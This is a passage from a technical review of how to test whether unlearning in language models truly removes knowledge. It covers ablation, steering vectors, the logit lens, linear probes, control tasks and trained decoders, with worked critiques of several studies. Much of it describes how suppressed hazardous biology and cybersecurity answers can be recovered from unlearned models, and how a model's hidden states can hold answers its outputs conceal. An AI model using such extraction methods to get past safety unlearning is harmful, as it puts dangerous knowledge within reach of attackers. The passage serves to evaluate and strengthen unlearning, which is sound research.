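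Ablating one direction per layer recovered only 45% of the biology accuracy that NPO had removed from Zephyr, which makes the steering result for NPO notable. The two experiments differ in model, facts and scoring, so steering may not be stronger than ablation in general. They still show that a substantial part of NPO's effect is common to different facts, at least when a model learned those facts in a short round of fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues note that knowledge from a model's main training may respond differently.

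All these figures are upper bounds because Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength and the number of layers on the forget set, which inflates scores. They did this to estimate the most an attacker could extract. For Qwen, they steered three consecutive layers at a strength of 0.5 for English and Chinese and 0.8 for the other languages. For Gemma, the strengths ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, so some vectors were longer than the hidden states they changed. Xiang and colleagues later found that steering every layer at a much lower strength also works, which leaves only the strength to choose.

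### Random vectors and noise

Adding a random vector is the extreme case of a low-information test. It is also a control for other steering vectors, because any large disturbance might stop the model from refusing. Xiang and colleagues replaced g with random vectors of the same length and found small, inconsistent gains, well below those from g.

They suggest that the random vectors dilute the signal that unlearning added. In Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden states, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Adding one half as long as the hidden state therefore makes the state about 12% longer. When the next layer rescales the state to a standard length, the original components shrink to 89% of their former size. The answer shrinks as much as the suppression does, so dilution can only help if the suppression is more sensitive to shrinking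 than the answer is.

Ablating a random direction disturbs the model much less than adding a random vector does. It removes only the component along that direction, about 2% of the state's length, so it's unsurprising that ablating random directions recovered no significant accuracy in the RMU replication. A tester who steers should also add random vectors at the same strength as the steering vector, because random ablation can't show what a disturbance of that size would do.

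For Qwen, Xiang and colleagues used random vectors as a control, with the settings they had tuned for g. A different strength or choice of layers might have suited the random vectors better. It would be fairer to tune g and the random vectors in the same way, and to repeat the test with many random draws to see how often chance produces a given gain.

Chen and colleagues' audit also uses random noise, but only to blur the name in the question, not as the steering vector. It therefore resembles anonymised steering, with noise in place of a substitute name. Its vectors likewise exaggerate what the name contributes and may also exaggerate any suppression the name triggers.

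Adding a steering vector raised the Harry Potter model's score from 0.568 to 0.650, which closed 20% of the gap to the original model. Simply instructing the model to obey every request raised it to 0.779. One TOFU model rose from 0.503 to 0.590, closing 39% of its gap, so these results are not evidence that broad topics are easier to recover. But the TOFU rise was measured on only 16 questions and equals about one and a half more correct answers. All 12 unlearned versions of Phi-3, a smaller model, already scored above the original's 0.629, so steering had no gap to close.

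### Why the source text is a poor guide

Searching a steering vector's source prompts for the answers may not be enough to check it for leaks. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that a vector's effect doesn't depend simply on whether the desired behaviour appears in its source text. They built vectors from different sources for three chat models and tried to make the models mention a particular thing, adopt a style, refuse requests or write nonsense.

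Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over replies that showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most effective hidden states come from just before the model produces the behaviour.

Tests on 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, more cleanly separated the model preparing an answer from the answer appearing in the text. Hidden states from just before the answer produced much better steering vectors than states averaged over text that included it. The reported scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so the absolute numbers are probably too high. But on the style and behaviour tasks, the vectors from just before the answer still did better when the layer and strength were chosen on separate questions.

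In a test of unlearning, a prompt without the answer can therefore still produce a vector that contains it, if the model reading the prompt knows the answer. So searching the prompts for answers is not enough to rule out a leak. A vector from a text full of correct answers, on the other hand, may do little. Ye and colleagues steered towards behaviours and general relations, not individual facts, so they didn't measure how many separate answers a vector can contain.

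Ye and colleagues' work also supports Xiang and colleagues' choice to run two models on identical questions. A hidden state just before an answer reflects the chat format and the wording of the question as well as the behaviour of interest. Ye and colleagues removed much of the influence of format and wording by subtracting the hidden state produced by a matching prompt that lacked only the instruction and examples calling for the behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate of simple averaged vectors from 29% to 86%. Xiang and colleagues get a similar benefit because most of what the questions contribute cancels out between the two models, leaving the effect of unlearning.

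## Reading answers from hidden states with little or no training

Ablation and steering change a model's hidden states to see whether its answers change. A tester can also look for the answer in the hidden states without changing them. This can reveal an answer that the model computes but doesn't give, and it can't damage the model. However, it can only find what the model computed on that run. If unlearning disrupts the computation before the model retrieves the fact, the hidden states won't contain the answer, even if the fact is still in the weights.

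### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to earlier hidden states, which is possible because they have the same number of entries as the final one. On multiple-choice questions, the answer is the letter with the highest score, as usual.

In the two-number example, suppose the output layer scores "Canberra" by the first number and "I don't know" by the second. A model might retrieve the answer by layer 20, giving (3, 0), and add a refusal at layer 25, giving (3, 4). The model outputs "I don't know", but the lens shows "Canberra" at layer 20.

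Łucki and colleagues applied the lens to every layer of Zephyr-7B and its unlearned versions. In the original model, the correct letter became readable at layer 19 of 32. The table compares each model's ordinary accuracy with the lens's accuracy at the best layer.

| | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, ordinary answers | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Biology, lens | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
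| Biology in the chat format, ordinary answers | 63.5% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Biology in the chat format, lens | 63.5% | 31.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% |
| Cybersecurity, ordinary answers | 42.6% | 27.7% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Cybersecurity, lens | 42.7% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% |

The paper's text gives the lens accuracy for DPO as 56%, but no lens score in its tables matches this. The figure to use is 48.2%, or 50.7% for the chat format. The 56% may be an error, since an accuracy of 48.2% corresponds to recovering 56% of the lost accuracy, and the DPO model also scored 56.1% in one ablation experiment.

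The lens needs no training and uses the same output layer for every question, so it adds almost no information to the result. Łucki and colleagues also applied it to the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks and to the state between the two. Choosing the best of all 128 readings would add at most 7 bits of information. A clear success is therefore strong evidence that the model retained the knowledge.

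The lens clearly worked on the DPO model. It found about 260 more correct answers than the model gave, and the gain was just as large in the chat format. This is consistent with the model still working out the answer in its middle layers and turning it into a refusal later. Similarly, Xiang and colleagues found that the hidden states of a DPO model trained to say "I don't know" diverged sharply from the original model's only in the later layers.

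The NPO result is less certain. A gain of nine points is too large to come from picking the best layer, but it shrinks to about two in the chat format. On cybersecurity, the lens scored three points below the model's ordinary answers. This should be impossible on identical prompts, because the lens at the last layer gives the model's own output. In the lens prompts, Łucki and colleagues also told the model to answer with A, B, C or D, which probably explains the drop. Differences of two or three points between lens and ordinary scores therefore mean little.

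RMU shows no sign of recovery. Its gain of 1.9 points on biology is about the same as the original model's, and it has no gain in the chat format. Random guessing would also produce a small gain, because the tester reports the best layer's score. If the answers read from 32 layers were independent random guesses, the best layer would score about 2.5 points above average.

The lens may fail to find the right answer even if the model contains the knowledge. The output layer was trained on the last layer's hidden states, and earlier layers may represent the same information along other directions. A middle layer may also represent the content of the right option before any layer represents its letter.

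### Early linear probes and their opposite results

A linear probe replaces the output layer with weights that the tester fits to labelled examples. For four options, it computes four scores from the hidden state h:

score for option k = wₖ · h + bₖ

The lens first rescales the hidden state, then acts as a probe of this kind whose weights come from the model. A fitted probe can use directions that the output layer ignores, but it needs enough examples to find them.

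Two studies from early 2024 used linear probes and reached opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues got near-chance results at every layer, in both subjects and in models of different sizes, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The biology probes trained on only about 640 questions, half of the set, while a four-way probe on Zephyr has 16,384 weights. With so few examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, and it may do so along directions that don't carry over to new questions. Training the same probe on the original model would test for this problem. The lens shows that a readable answer exists there, so if the probe also failed on that model, it would show only that the probe had too few examples. Results from the first four layers provide no evidence about RMU, because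 it leaves those layers unchanged and their hidden states are the same in both models.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, probed the version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had unlearned Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions, each with one correct and one false answer in random order. The false answers were less plausible in the easy version of the questions and closely related to the books in the hard version. The researchers trained one probe per layer on the hidden state at the last token.

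On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. On hard questions, they were slightly less accurate on the unlearned model. In both cases, they were more accurate than the original model's own answers.

Lynch and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction without using any correct answers. It takes two versions of each question, one for each possible answer, and searches for a direction along which one version looks true whenever the other looks false. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used the labels to choose, which adds one bit of information per probe. On easy questions, the probes on both models also beat the original model's own answers. But some layers of the unlearned model gave much worse results, possibly because the search had found another feature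 that differed consistently between the two versions. On hard questions, the probes barely matched the models' own accuracy and varied from layer to layer.

These results show that the unlearned model still distinguished right from wrong answers, but a tester could have learned this without a probe. When Lynch and colleagues asked the unlearned model the two-choice questions directly, it did nearly as well as the original, so there was little suppressed accuracy for the probe to recover. The unlearning had mainly changed the words the model used when it continued a story, and these questions required only an A or a B. The easy questions also lack a useful control, since a model that had never been trained on the books might still pick the answer that sounded more like a story about wizards.

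Both probe results may be correct, and the different unlearning methods may explain why they are opposite. The Harry Potter model could still choose the right letter, while RMU models were close to guessing.

### A linear map for image classifiers

Linear readings have since produced similar evidence for image classifiers. In *One-Point Contraction*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested 14 unlearning methods on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). They used images outside the forget set to fit a linear map from the unlearned model's features to the original's, taking the features from the layer just before the classifier's output. They then applied the map to the forgotten images.

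The map restored most of the accuracy on forgotten images. The restored accuracy was within a few percent of the original model's according to the abstract, and within 5–15% according to the introduction. Jung and colleagues conclude that these methods distort the information in a way that a linear map can reverse, rather than erasing it.

The original model supplies the target for the map, but the same map applies to every image, so it can't store the labels of individual forgotten images. The recovered accuracy is harder to interpret. A classifier can recognise a cat in a photo it never trained on because it learned what cats look like from other photos, so a model retrained without that photo could pass the same test. A model can't work out an invented author's birthplace this way, because other authors' birthplaces don't reveal it. The image results are good evidence that unlearning often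 leaves useful features intact, but weaker evidence that the model retains anything specific to the forgotten images.

Jung and colleagues also propose a method that pulls the features of every forgotten image towards zero. If they all reach zero, any linear map sends them to the same point, so it can't separate them. This was the only method in their comparison that withstood the test. However, even if the features collapse at one layer, they may still differ between images at earlier layers.

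### How an answer can be in the hidden state but not in the output

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that the last hidden state can contain a lot of information about an answer while the output contains almost none. The output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if a step along some direction v raises all the scores equally, the output doesn't depend on where the state lies along v.

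To measure how close a direction comes to this, they define

Δ(v) = the smallest value, over all numbers λ, of max |(Wv)ᵢ − λ|

where (Wv)ᵢ is the change in token i's score for a step of length one along v. This works out as half the difference between the largest and smallest changes. If Δ(v) is at most ε, the direction is ε-insensitive.

Take a model with two tokens, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and a hidden state (x, y). Suppose the scores are

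Canberra: x + 2y  
Sydney: −x + 2y

A step along y raises both scores by 2, so Δ is zero for that direction. Suppose the model stores the answer in y, as 3 for Canberra and −3 for Sydney, with x at 0. The scores are (6, 6) when the answer is Canberra and (−6, −6) when it is Sydney. The model gives each city a probability of 50% in both cases, but anyone who reads y knows the answer.

If the output layer is slightly sensitive to y, the output reveals a little of the answer. For example, changing the two coefficients of y to 2.1 and 1.9 makes Δ equal to 0.1, and the model then gives the right city a probability of 65%. If the two cities are equally likely to be right, the hidden state still contains the full 1 bit, while a token sampled from the output reveals about 0.06 bits.

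The theorem gives general bounds. Let S be the answer and μ_S the average position along v of hidden states that go with that answer. Individual states scatter around this average with normally distributed noise of variance τ². Then

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

information about S in the output, given the prompt ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Here N(μ_S) is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ_S is normally distributed. The first bound guarantees more information in the hidden state when the positions for different answers are far apart compared with the noise. The second limits the output to little information when the output layer is nearly insensitive to v. For example, if μ_S is normally distributed with variance 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, the hidden state contains at least 1.66 bits about the answer and the output contains at most 0.13.

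ε depends only on the output layer, which the first bound doesn't involve. A developer could therefore reduce ε to zero and suppress the output without removing anything from the hidden state. This proves that output scores alone can't establish removal.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows only that this can happen, and Reisizadeh and colleagues don't measure Δ(v) in any real unlearned model. In the example, an insensitive direction had to exist because there were only two tokens and two numbers. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers, a step along v would have to change all 32,000 scores almost equally, and no such direction is guaranteed to exist.

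RMU can't have made the output layer less sensitive, because it retrains only layers 5 to 7. The theorem could explain RMU's effect only if the answer ended up along a direction to which the output layer was already insensitive. The theorem also covers only the last step from hidden state to output, but an unlearning method can block an answer at any layer.

Some of the assumptions also fit language models poorly. The theorem treats the scatter around μ_S as noise that is independent of the prompt and the answer, but a model run without added randomness always produces the same hidden state for the same prompt, so there is no such noise. The first bound also requires answers that vary continuously. If the answers come from a finite list, such as four options, the entropy power is zero and the bound shows only that the information is at least zero.

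The second bound has a different problem. When a question has only one right answer, the prompt already determines S, so the output adds no information about S once the prompt is known, even if the model answers perfectly. Under the paper's assumptions, the same proof works without conditioning on the prompt, and that version gives the comparison one would want.

None of this affects the two-token example, which follows directly from how softmax works. But experiments are needed to show whether answers stay hidden this way in real models. Reisizadeh and colleagues report some that use decoders trained on hidden states, though the training itself might supply answers.

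### Why the lens finds nothing after RMU

The theorem describes an answer that is in the hidden state but missing from the output. RMU seems instead to remove the answer from the hidden states while leaving it in the weights. Reading the RMU model's biology answers with the lens gives 31.8% accuracy, close to guessing, but ablating the direction that RMU added restores accuracy to 64.7%.

The order of the layers explains the disagreement. RMU adds its junk vector at layers 5 to 7, but in the original model the lens doesn't reveal the correct letter until layer 19. The layers in between have to work out the answer from the question, and after RMU they receive a scrambled version of the question.

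In the earlier example, RMU's junk vector reduced the useful part of a hidden state to 29% of the state's length. Suppose that this part identifies the question about Australia's capital, and that a later layer retrieves "Canberra" only when this part makes up at least half of the length. The later layer then doesn't retrieve the answer, so "Canberra" appears in no hidden state and a lens or probe can't find it. But the weights that retrieve the answer are unchanged, so they retrieve it once ablation removes the junk.

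The experiments support this account. Ablation at layers 5 to 7 was enough for full recovery, so the unmodified later layers must still be able to produce the answers. A multiple-choice reading also normally uses the last token, which is almost always affected because it comes after any trigger word in the question.

Łucki and colleagues write that unlearning methods remove knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than DPO does. For RMU, this is a fair description of the hidden states, but it gives little information about the weights. They also note that their lens result agrees with Li and colleagues' probes. This agreement adds limited evidence because both tests were applied to the same disrupted computation, and even a better probe would not help if the model never retrieved the answer.

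### When to read and when to intervene

Reading answers from hidden states works best when suppression comes late, after the model has retrieved the answer, so it is a natural first test for DPO and other training that teaches refusals. It takes little compute, and it shows the layers at which the answer appears and then disappears, which helps the tester decide where to ablate or steer. When a method changes the early layers, as RMU does, ablation or steering is a better test, because only an intervention can give the later layers something like their normal input.

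The two kinds of test can also explain each other's results.

| | Intervention restores the answers | Intervention restores nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading finds the answers | The model retrieves the knowledge, and the intervention removes what blocks it from the output | The model retrieves the knowledge, but something else blocks it, or the intervention did too much damage |
| Reading finds nothing | Unlearning probably disrupts retrieval, as with RMU, or the reading looked in the wrong place | The knowledge may be gone, or both tests may have missed it |

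The table assumes that neither test supplied the answers. The lens meets this condition almost automatically, while a fitted probe needs its own check.

When the lens shows no answer but an intervention recovers it, the tester can apply the lens again with the intervention in place. If RMU blocks retrieval as described above, the correct letters should become readable again at about layer 19 once ablation has removed the junk. If the final answers returned but the letters stayed unreadable in the middle layers, the problem would be the lens rather than blocked retrieval.

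A null reading from the lens can be even weaker evidence of removal than a failure on the hypothetical low-information test described earlier, which had a likelihood ratio of 0.41. Suppose the lens performs as well as that test when suppression comes late, but finds answers in only 3% of models in which unlearning disrupts retrieval, against 2% of models without the knowledge. For disrupted retrieval, a null reading then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.98, or 0.99, so it is almost no evidence of removal. A tester who doesn't know how a model unlearned can't tell which ratio applies, and should not report a null reading as removal until interventions at the early layers have also failed.

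## When training the probe supplies the answer

Unlike the logit lens, a linear probe can learn answers from the tester. A yes-or-no probe on Zephyr's hidden states, which have 4,096 numbers each, has one weight for each number plus a constant, so it can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points, provided that the points have no special alignment. WMDP has only 1,273 biology questions, so the probe could learn every label even if a tester assigned them by tossing a coin. Therefore, only the probe's accuracy on questions it wasn't trained on is evidence about the model.

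Even held-out accuracy is informative only if the training questions don't give away the held-out answers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do on new examples through memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. The probe read each word's hidden state and chose among 45 tags, such as noun or verb.

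For comparison, the researchers built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because the researchers invented them. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. This also works on held-out sentences, since most of their words occur in the training sentences too. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

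| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gave almost no gain in accuracy on the real tags but let the probe memorise most of the random ones. Cutting it to ten units lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not.

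Hewitt and Liang also ran the linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The probe was 96.3% accurate on this network and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy hardly distinguished the untrained network from the trained one. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

In a test of unlearning that uses TOFU, an author's name appears in many questions, so a probe can identify the author and output what it learned about them in training. A control task could give each author a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control that gives every position in a chain of reasoning a random label, and another that shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. Shuffling the real labels among questions about the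 same TOFU author would show whether a probe can do more than identify the author.

Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from trained prompts learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Unlearning can also scramble the names in the hidden states, which would make random labels harder to learn. A tester should therefore measure selectivity separately on each model.

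Random labels also don't reveal whether the questions contain clues to the answer. Suppose the correct option is usually the longest. A probe can learn this rule from the real labels but not from random ones, so its selectivity will be high even if the model knows no biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property in question. Here they encode the length of the options rather than the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove, so the same probe would do just as well on a never-exposed model.

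### How much the probe had to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring the difference in bits. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both train the same probe on everything sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block needs:

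codelength = t₁ log₂ K + total loss in bits on every later block

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, which the sender transmits without a probe, and K is the number of possible labels. The loss on each later block is the probe's loss before it trains on that block.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's second layer, accuracy was 97.3% for real tags and 89.4% for random ones, but the codelengths were 115,000 and 717,000 bits. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the codelength was still shorter for real tags (173,000 bits) than for random ones (302,000 bits).

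The excess description length defined earlier is the codelength minus the total loss that the finished probe would have on the same number of fresh examples. Suppose two probes each train on 640 four-option questions, starting at a loss of 2 bits per question and ending at 1.2. One reaches 1.2 bits after 40 questions, while the other takes 400.

| Invented figures | Fast probe | Slow probe |
|---|---|---|
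| Codelength | 800 bits | 1,088 bits |
| Excess description length | 32 bits | 320 bits |
| Loss on fresh questions | 1.2 bits | 1.2 bits |

The fast probe is better evidence of retention because its training supplied a tenth as much information. But a short codelength, like a small excess description length, can't exclude the possibility that the probe learned a simple rule such as "choose the longest option".

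### TOFU questions are not independent

Feng and colleagues tested whether training on some TOFU questions helps a model answer others. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of the 200 invented authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU existed, so it had no earlier exposure to the dataset. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. They conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations through which training on the retain set can teach a model about the forget set.

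They expected no improvement, reasoning that each question was about a different person. But there are ten questions per author, so this is true only if all ten stay on the same side of the split. They don't describe splitting the questions by author. With a random split, about 37% of the held-out questions would share an author with at least one of 100 training questions. With 500 training questions, about 93% would.

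Several things could therefore have caused the rise. The model may have learned facts about an author from one question and used them in another. It may have learned patterns that hold across authors, for example that GPT-4 tends to give an author a genre that suits their country. It may also have learned to handle the multiple-choice format, or to spot the style of a correct option. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but any of them would raise a probe's score as well as a fine-tuned model's, even if the model had retained nothing.

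### A decoder with 263 million weights

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder on every layer of each unlearned model to test their theorem that a hidden state can carry an answer missing from the output. Each decoder is a matrix that converts a hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, so before training it is essentially the logit lens.

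The researchers trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set, keeping the model fixed. The decoder learned to predict each token of the true answer from the hidden state before it. Training lasted up to 50 passes over the data, stopping early after three passes without improvement. They then had each decoder write answers to the remaining 20% of the questions.

They argue that this is a stricter test than multiple choice, because a model can fail to rank four options and still hold enough information for someone to write out the answer. That is a fair criticism of multiple-choice probes, but their decoder can also store far more answers than such a probe can.

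The TOFU experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers and whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The decoder therefore has about 263 million weights, roughly a fifth as many as the model itself. It trained on 320 answers, so it has over 800,000 weights per answer. By comparison, the four-option probe on Zephyr has 16,384 weights in total. Stopping early limits how much of this capacity the decoder can use, but memorizing 320 short answers takes very little of it.

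The forget set contains 20 authors with 20 questions each, and Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting it by question–answer pair, not by author. If they split the pairs at random, each held-out question would have about 15 training questions on the same author. Suppose one training answer says that a childhood in Santiago shaped an author's novels, and a held-out question asks where the author was born. The decoder can learn to raise the score of "Santiago" whenever the hidden state contains the author's name, and would then answer correctly even if the model had never learned where the author was born.

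### What the decoders recovered

On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues count an answer as correct if a separate language model judges that it implies the true one. For almost all unlearning methods, the decoders on hidden layers scored higher than the model's own output. The original model answered only 26.7% of the forget-set questions correctly, compared with 18.6% after NPO and 17.4% after RMU, so there was little knowledge to recover. A score near 20% on 80 held-out questions also has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

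The MUSE experiments used Llama-2-7B, with 100 news articles and 100 questions about the news. Several unlearning methods reduced verbatim copying in the model's output almost to zero, but the decoders reproduced a significant amount of the text from several layers. On the questions, decoders in the final layers scored higher than the model's own output for every method. In one example, three unlearned models gave the wrong year for a celebrity's party, while decoders at layer 28 gave the correct one. But an 80/20 split of 100 questions leaves only 20 for the test, and questions about the same article can appear in both the training and test sets. A decoder trained on news articles will also learn how such articles are usually worded, which raises its word overlap with any other article.

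The researchers turned WMDP's biology questions into open-ended questions and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 4 for how much hazardous knowledge they revealed. The decoders recovered substantial content from models whose own answers revealed almost none. RMU leaked more than NPO and SimNPO, a simplified NPO, even though it had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the three.

The RMU result is surprising because the logit lens found no answers after RMU, and Li and colleagues' linear probes found almost none. The decoder may have read information that those tests missed. But training on about 1,000 answers on hazardous biology could also have taught it their vocabulary and typical content. A grader that gives partial credit would reward that vocabulary and content even when the specific answer was wrong.

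The relearning results in the same paper show that training on forget-set text can add knowledge beyond what the original model had. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set, a model unlearned with gradient difference scored 31.9% on TOFU, more than the original model's 26.7%. On MUSE, the SimNPO model's verbatim score after relearning was 78.9, compared with 56.3 for the original. Unlike relearning, training a decoder leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it also uses the answers as training data.

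Training a decoder in the same way on a model that was never exposed to the unlearned material would show how much of the answer comes from the decoder's training. Neither the main paper nor its appendices report this control, though it is feasible for TOFU and MUSE. The decoder's score before training would also be a useful baseline, because it would separate what was already readable through the output layer from what the decoder learned.

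A version of Hewitt and Liang's control task would also work. The tester could swap the biographies of pairs of authors in the decoder's training data, so that questions about one author come with the other's answers. If the decoder then answered held-out questions about the first author with facts about the second, it must have learned those facts from its training data, because the model has never linked them to the first author.

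Without these controls, the decoder results are compatible with retained knowledge but are not strong evidence of it.

### Unlearning against a decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues also use the decoders to train a model. Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), minimises

forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average decoder loss

The forget loss is the NPO loss. The decoder loss measures how badly the best available decoders predict the forget-set text from the hidden states of chosen layers. Because of the minus sign, training changes the model so that even these decoders fail. The chosen layers were 8, 10, 12 and 14 for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, and 24, 26, 28 and 30 for Llama-2-7B. The decoders added about two hours to training.

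On TOFU, PARS lowered the output score to 13.0%, the best result in the comparison, and the score on retained authors was higher than the original model's. On MUSE, PARS was the most resistant to relearning.

| After relearning on MUSE | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Questions about the news | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |

The table gives reductions of 35% and 10% relative to SAM, a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning, but the paper's text gives 61% and 19%. The introduction also describes forgetting on TOFU as "perfect", although a score of 13.0% is not perfect. After relearning on TOFU, PARS scored 20.4%, the same as NPO.

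One result suggests that PARS may suppress the forget set too strongly. Min-K%++ tests whether a text was in the training data by measuring how unusual its least likely tokens are, in standard deviations. The original model scored −1.8 and the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, but PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but as with MUSE's test of this kind, a score this low could reveal that a text was in the forget set.

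### Holding out whole texts

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) use a much smaller probe and better controls. They test whether a model's hidden states distinguish texts it has memorised from texts it hasn't. Their main set for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters, contains seven familiar texts, such as the openings of software licences. Each is paired with a paraphrase in a similar style that the model hasn't memorised. They put 24 neutral prefixes in front of each text and record the hidden state at the text's last token.

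The probe trains on six of the texts and their paraphrases, then classifies the seventh pair, and this repeats until every text has been the test case. Since the probe never trains on the text in the test, it can succeed only by detecting something that memorised texts have in common, rather than features of a particular licence.

Rupa and Andy then subtract the same probe's accuracy at separating two sets of paraphrases, neither of which is memorised. The difference is their memorisation gap. They also shuffle the labels to measure the probe's chance accuracy, and repeat the test on a randomly initialised copy of the model, which has learned nothing.

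| Memorisation gap | Pythia-70M | Randomly initialised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over six layers | +0.323 | +0.188 |
| Highest layer reading | +0.643 (layer 4) | +0.327 (layer 1) |
| Last layer | +0.241 | −0.042 |

An untrained network produced nearly three-fifths of the average gap. Without this control, a tester would have attributed the whole gap to memorisation. Rupa and Andy base their claims on the deeper layers, where the untrained network's gap disappears.

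A randomly initialised model controls for clues that remain in the tokens themselves, but it can't fully replace a never-exposed model because it hasn't learned English. A model trained on English text with no software licences might still assign the original wording a higher probability than the paraphrase, and a probe could detect this difference in its deeper layers.

A larger test on 30 texts from Pythia's training data has a similar weakness. The probe classified held-out texts with 96.5% accuracy, far above the average of 55.6% with shuffled labels. But Rupa and Andy chose these texts because the model reproduced them best, and chose the comparison texts because it reproduced them worst. The probe may therefore have detected predictable text, whether or not the model had memorised it.

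Their best comparison uses a tiny transformer that they trained to memorise fixed endings for nine openings. They trained a second, never-exposed model on the same openings with a new random ending each time, so it had no fixed text to memorise. They then trained the first model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the never-exposed model, its teacher.

| Model | Probability of a memorised ending | Probe accuracy at its best layer | Probe accuracy at layer 3 |
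|---|---|---|---|
| Student before imitation | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Student after imitation | 0.000026 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Never-exposed teacher | 0.0000072 | 0.661 | 0.589 |

After imitation, the student behaved almost exactly like its teacher, but the probe's accuracy at identifying which openings had once had fixed endings was still 0.922. Its best accuracy on the teacher was 0.661, using the word vectors before the first layer. The student scored 0.656 there before imitation, so this part of the accuracy reflects the wording of the openings. The 0.26 gap between student and teacher is therefore much better evidence of a surviving trace than the student's 0.922 alone.

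However, the trace shows only that an opening once had a fixed ending, not what the ending was. In Pythia-70M, ablating the probe's direction at layer 4 eliminated the gap at that layer but barely affected the model's ability to recite the texts. The log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Recall therefore hardly depends on the direction the probe reads, and a developer could erase that direction while the text stayed in the weights.

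The trace also depends on how the model learned. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M to memorise a new secret, the probe trained on naturally memorised texts did no better than chance at classifying it in nearly every layer. Even a probe that generalises well from one licence to another can therefore miss knowledge that the model learned in a different way. This result also supports the earlier caution about applying TOFU results to knowledge from a model's main training.

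### When zero accuracy is not erasure

Rupa and Andy's unlearning method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), trains the model so that memorised texts and their paraphrases have similar positions along the probe's direction at each layer. After PGA, a new probe at Pythia-70M's last layer classified every held-out text wrongly (accuracy 0.000).

The May 2026 version of the paper presented accuracy below chance as stronger erasure than accuracy at chance. The current version rejects this reading, because reversing every answer from a probe that is always wrong makes them all correct. The researchers therefore replace each accuracy a with the larger of a and 1 − a, which turns 0.000 into 1.000. By this measure, PGA reversed the signal instead of removing it.

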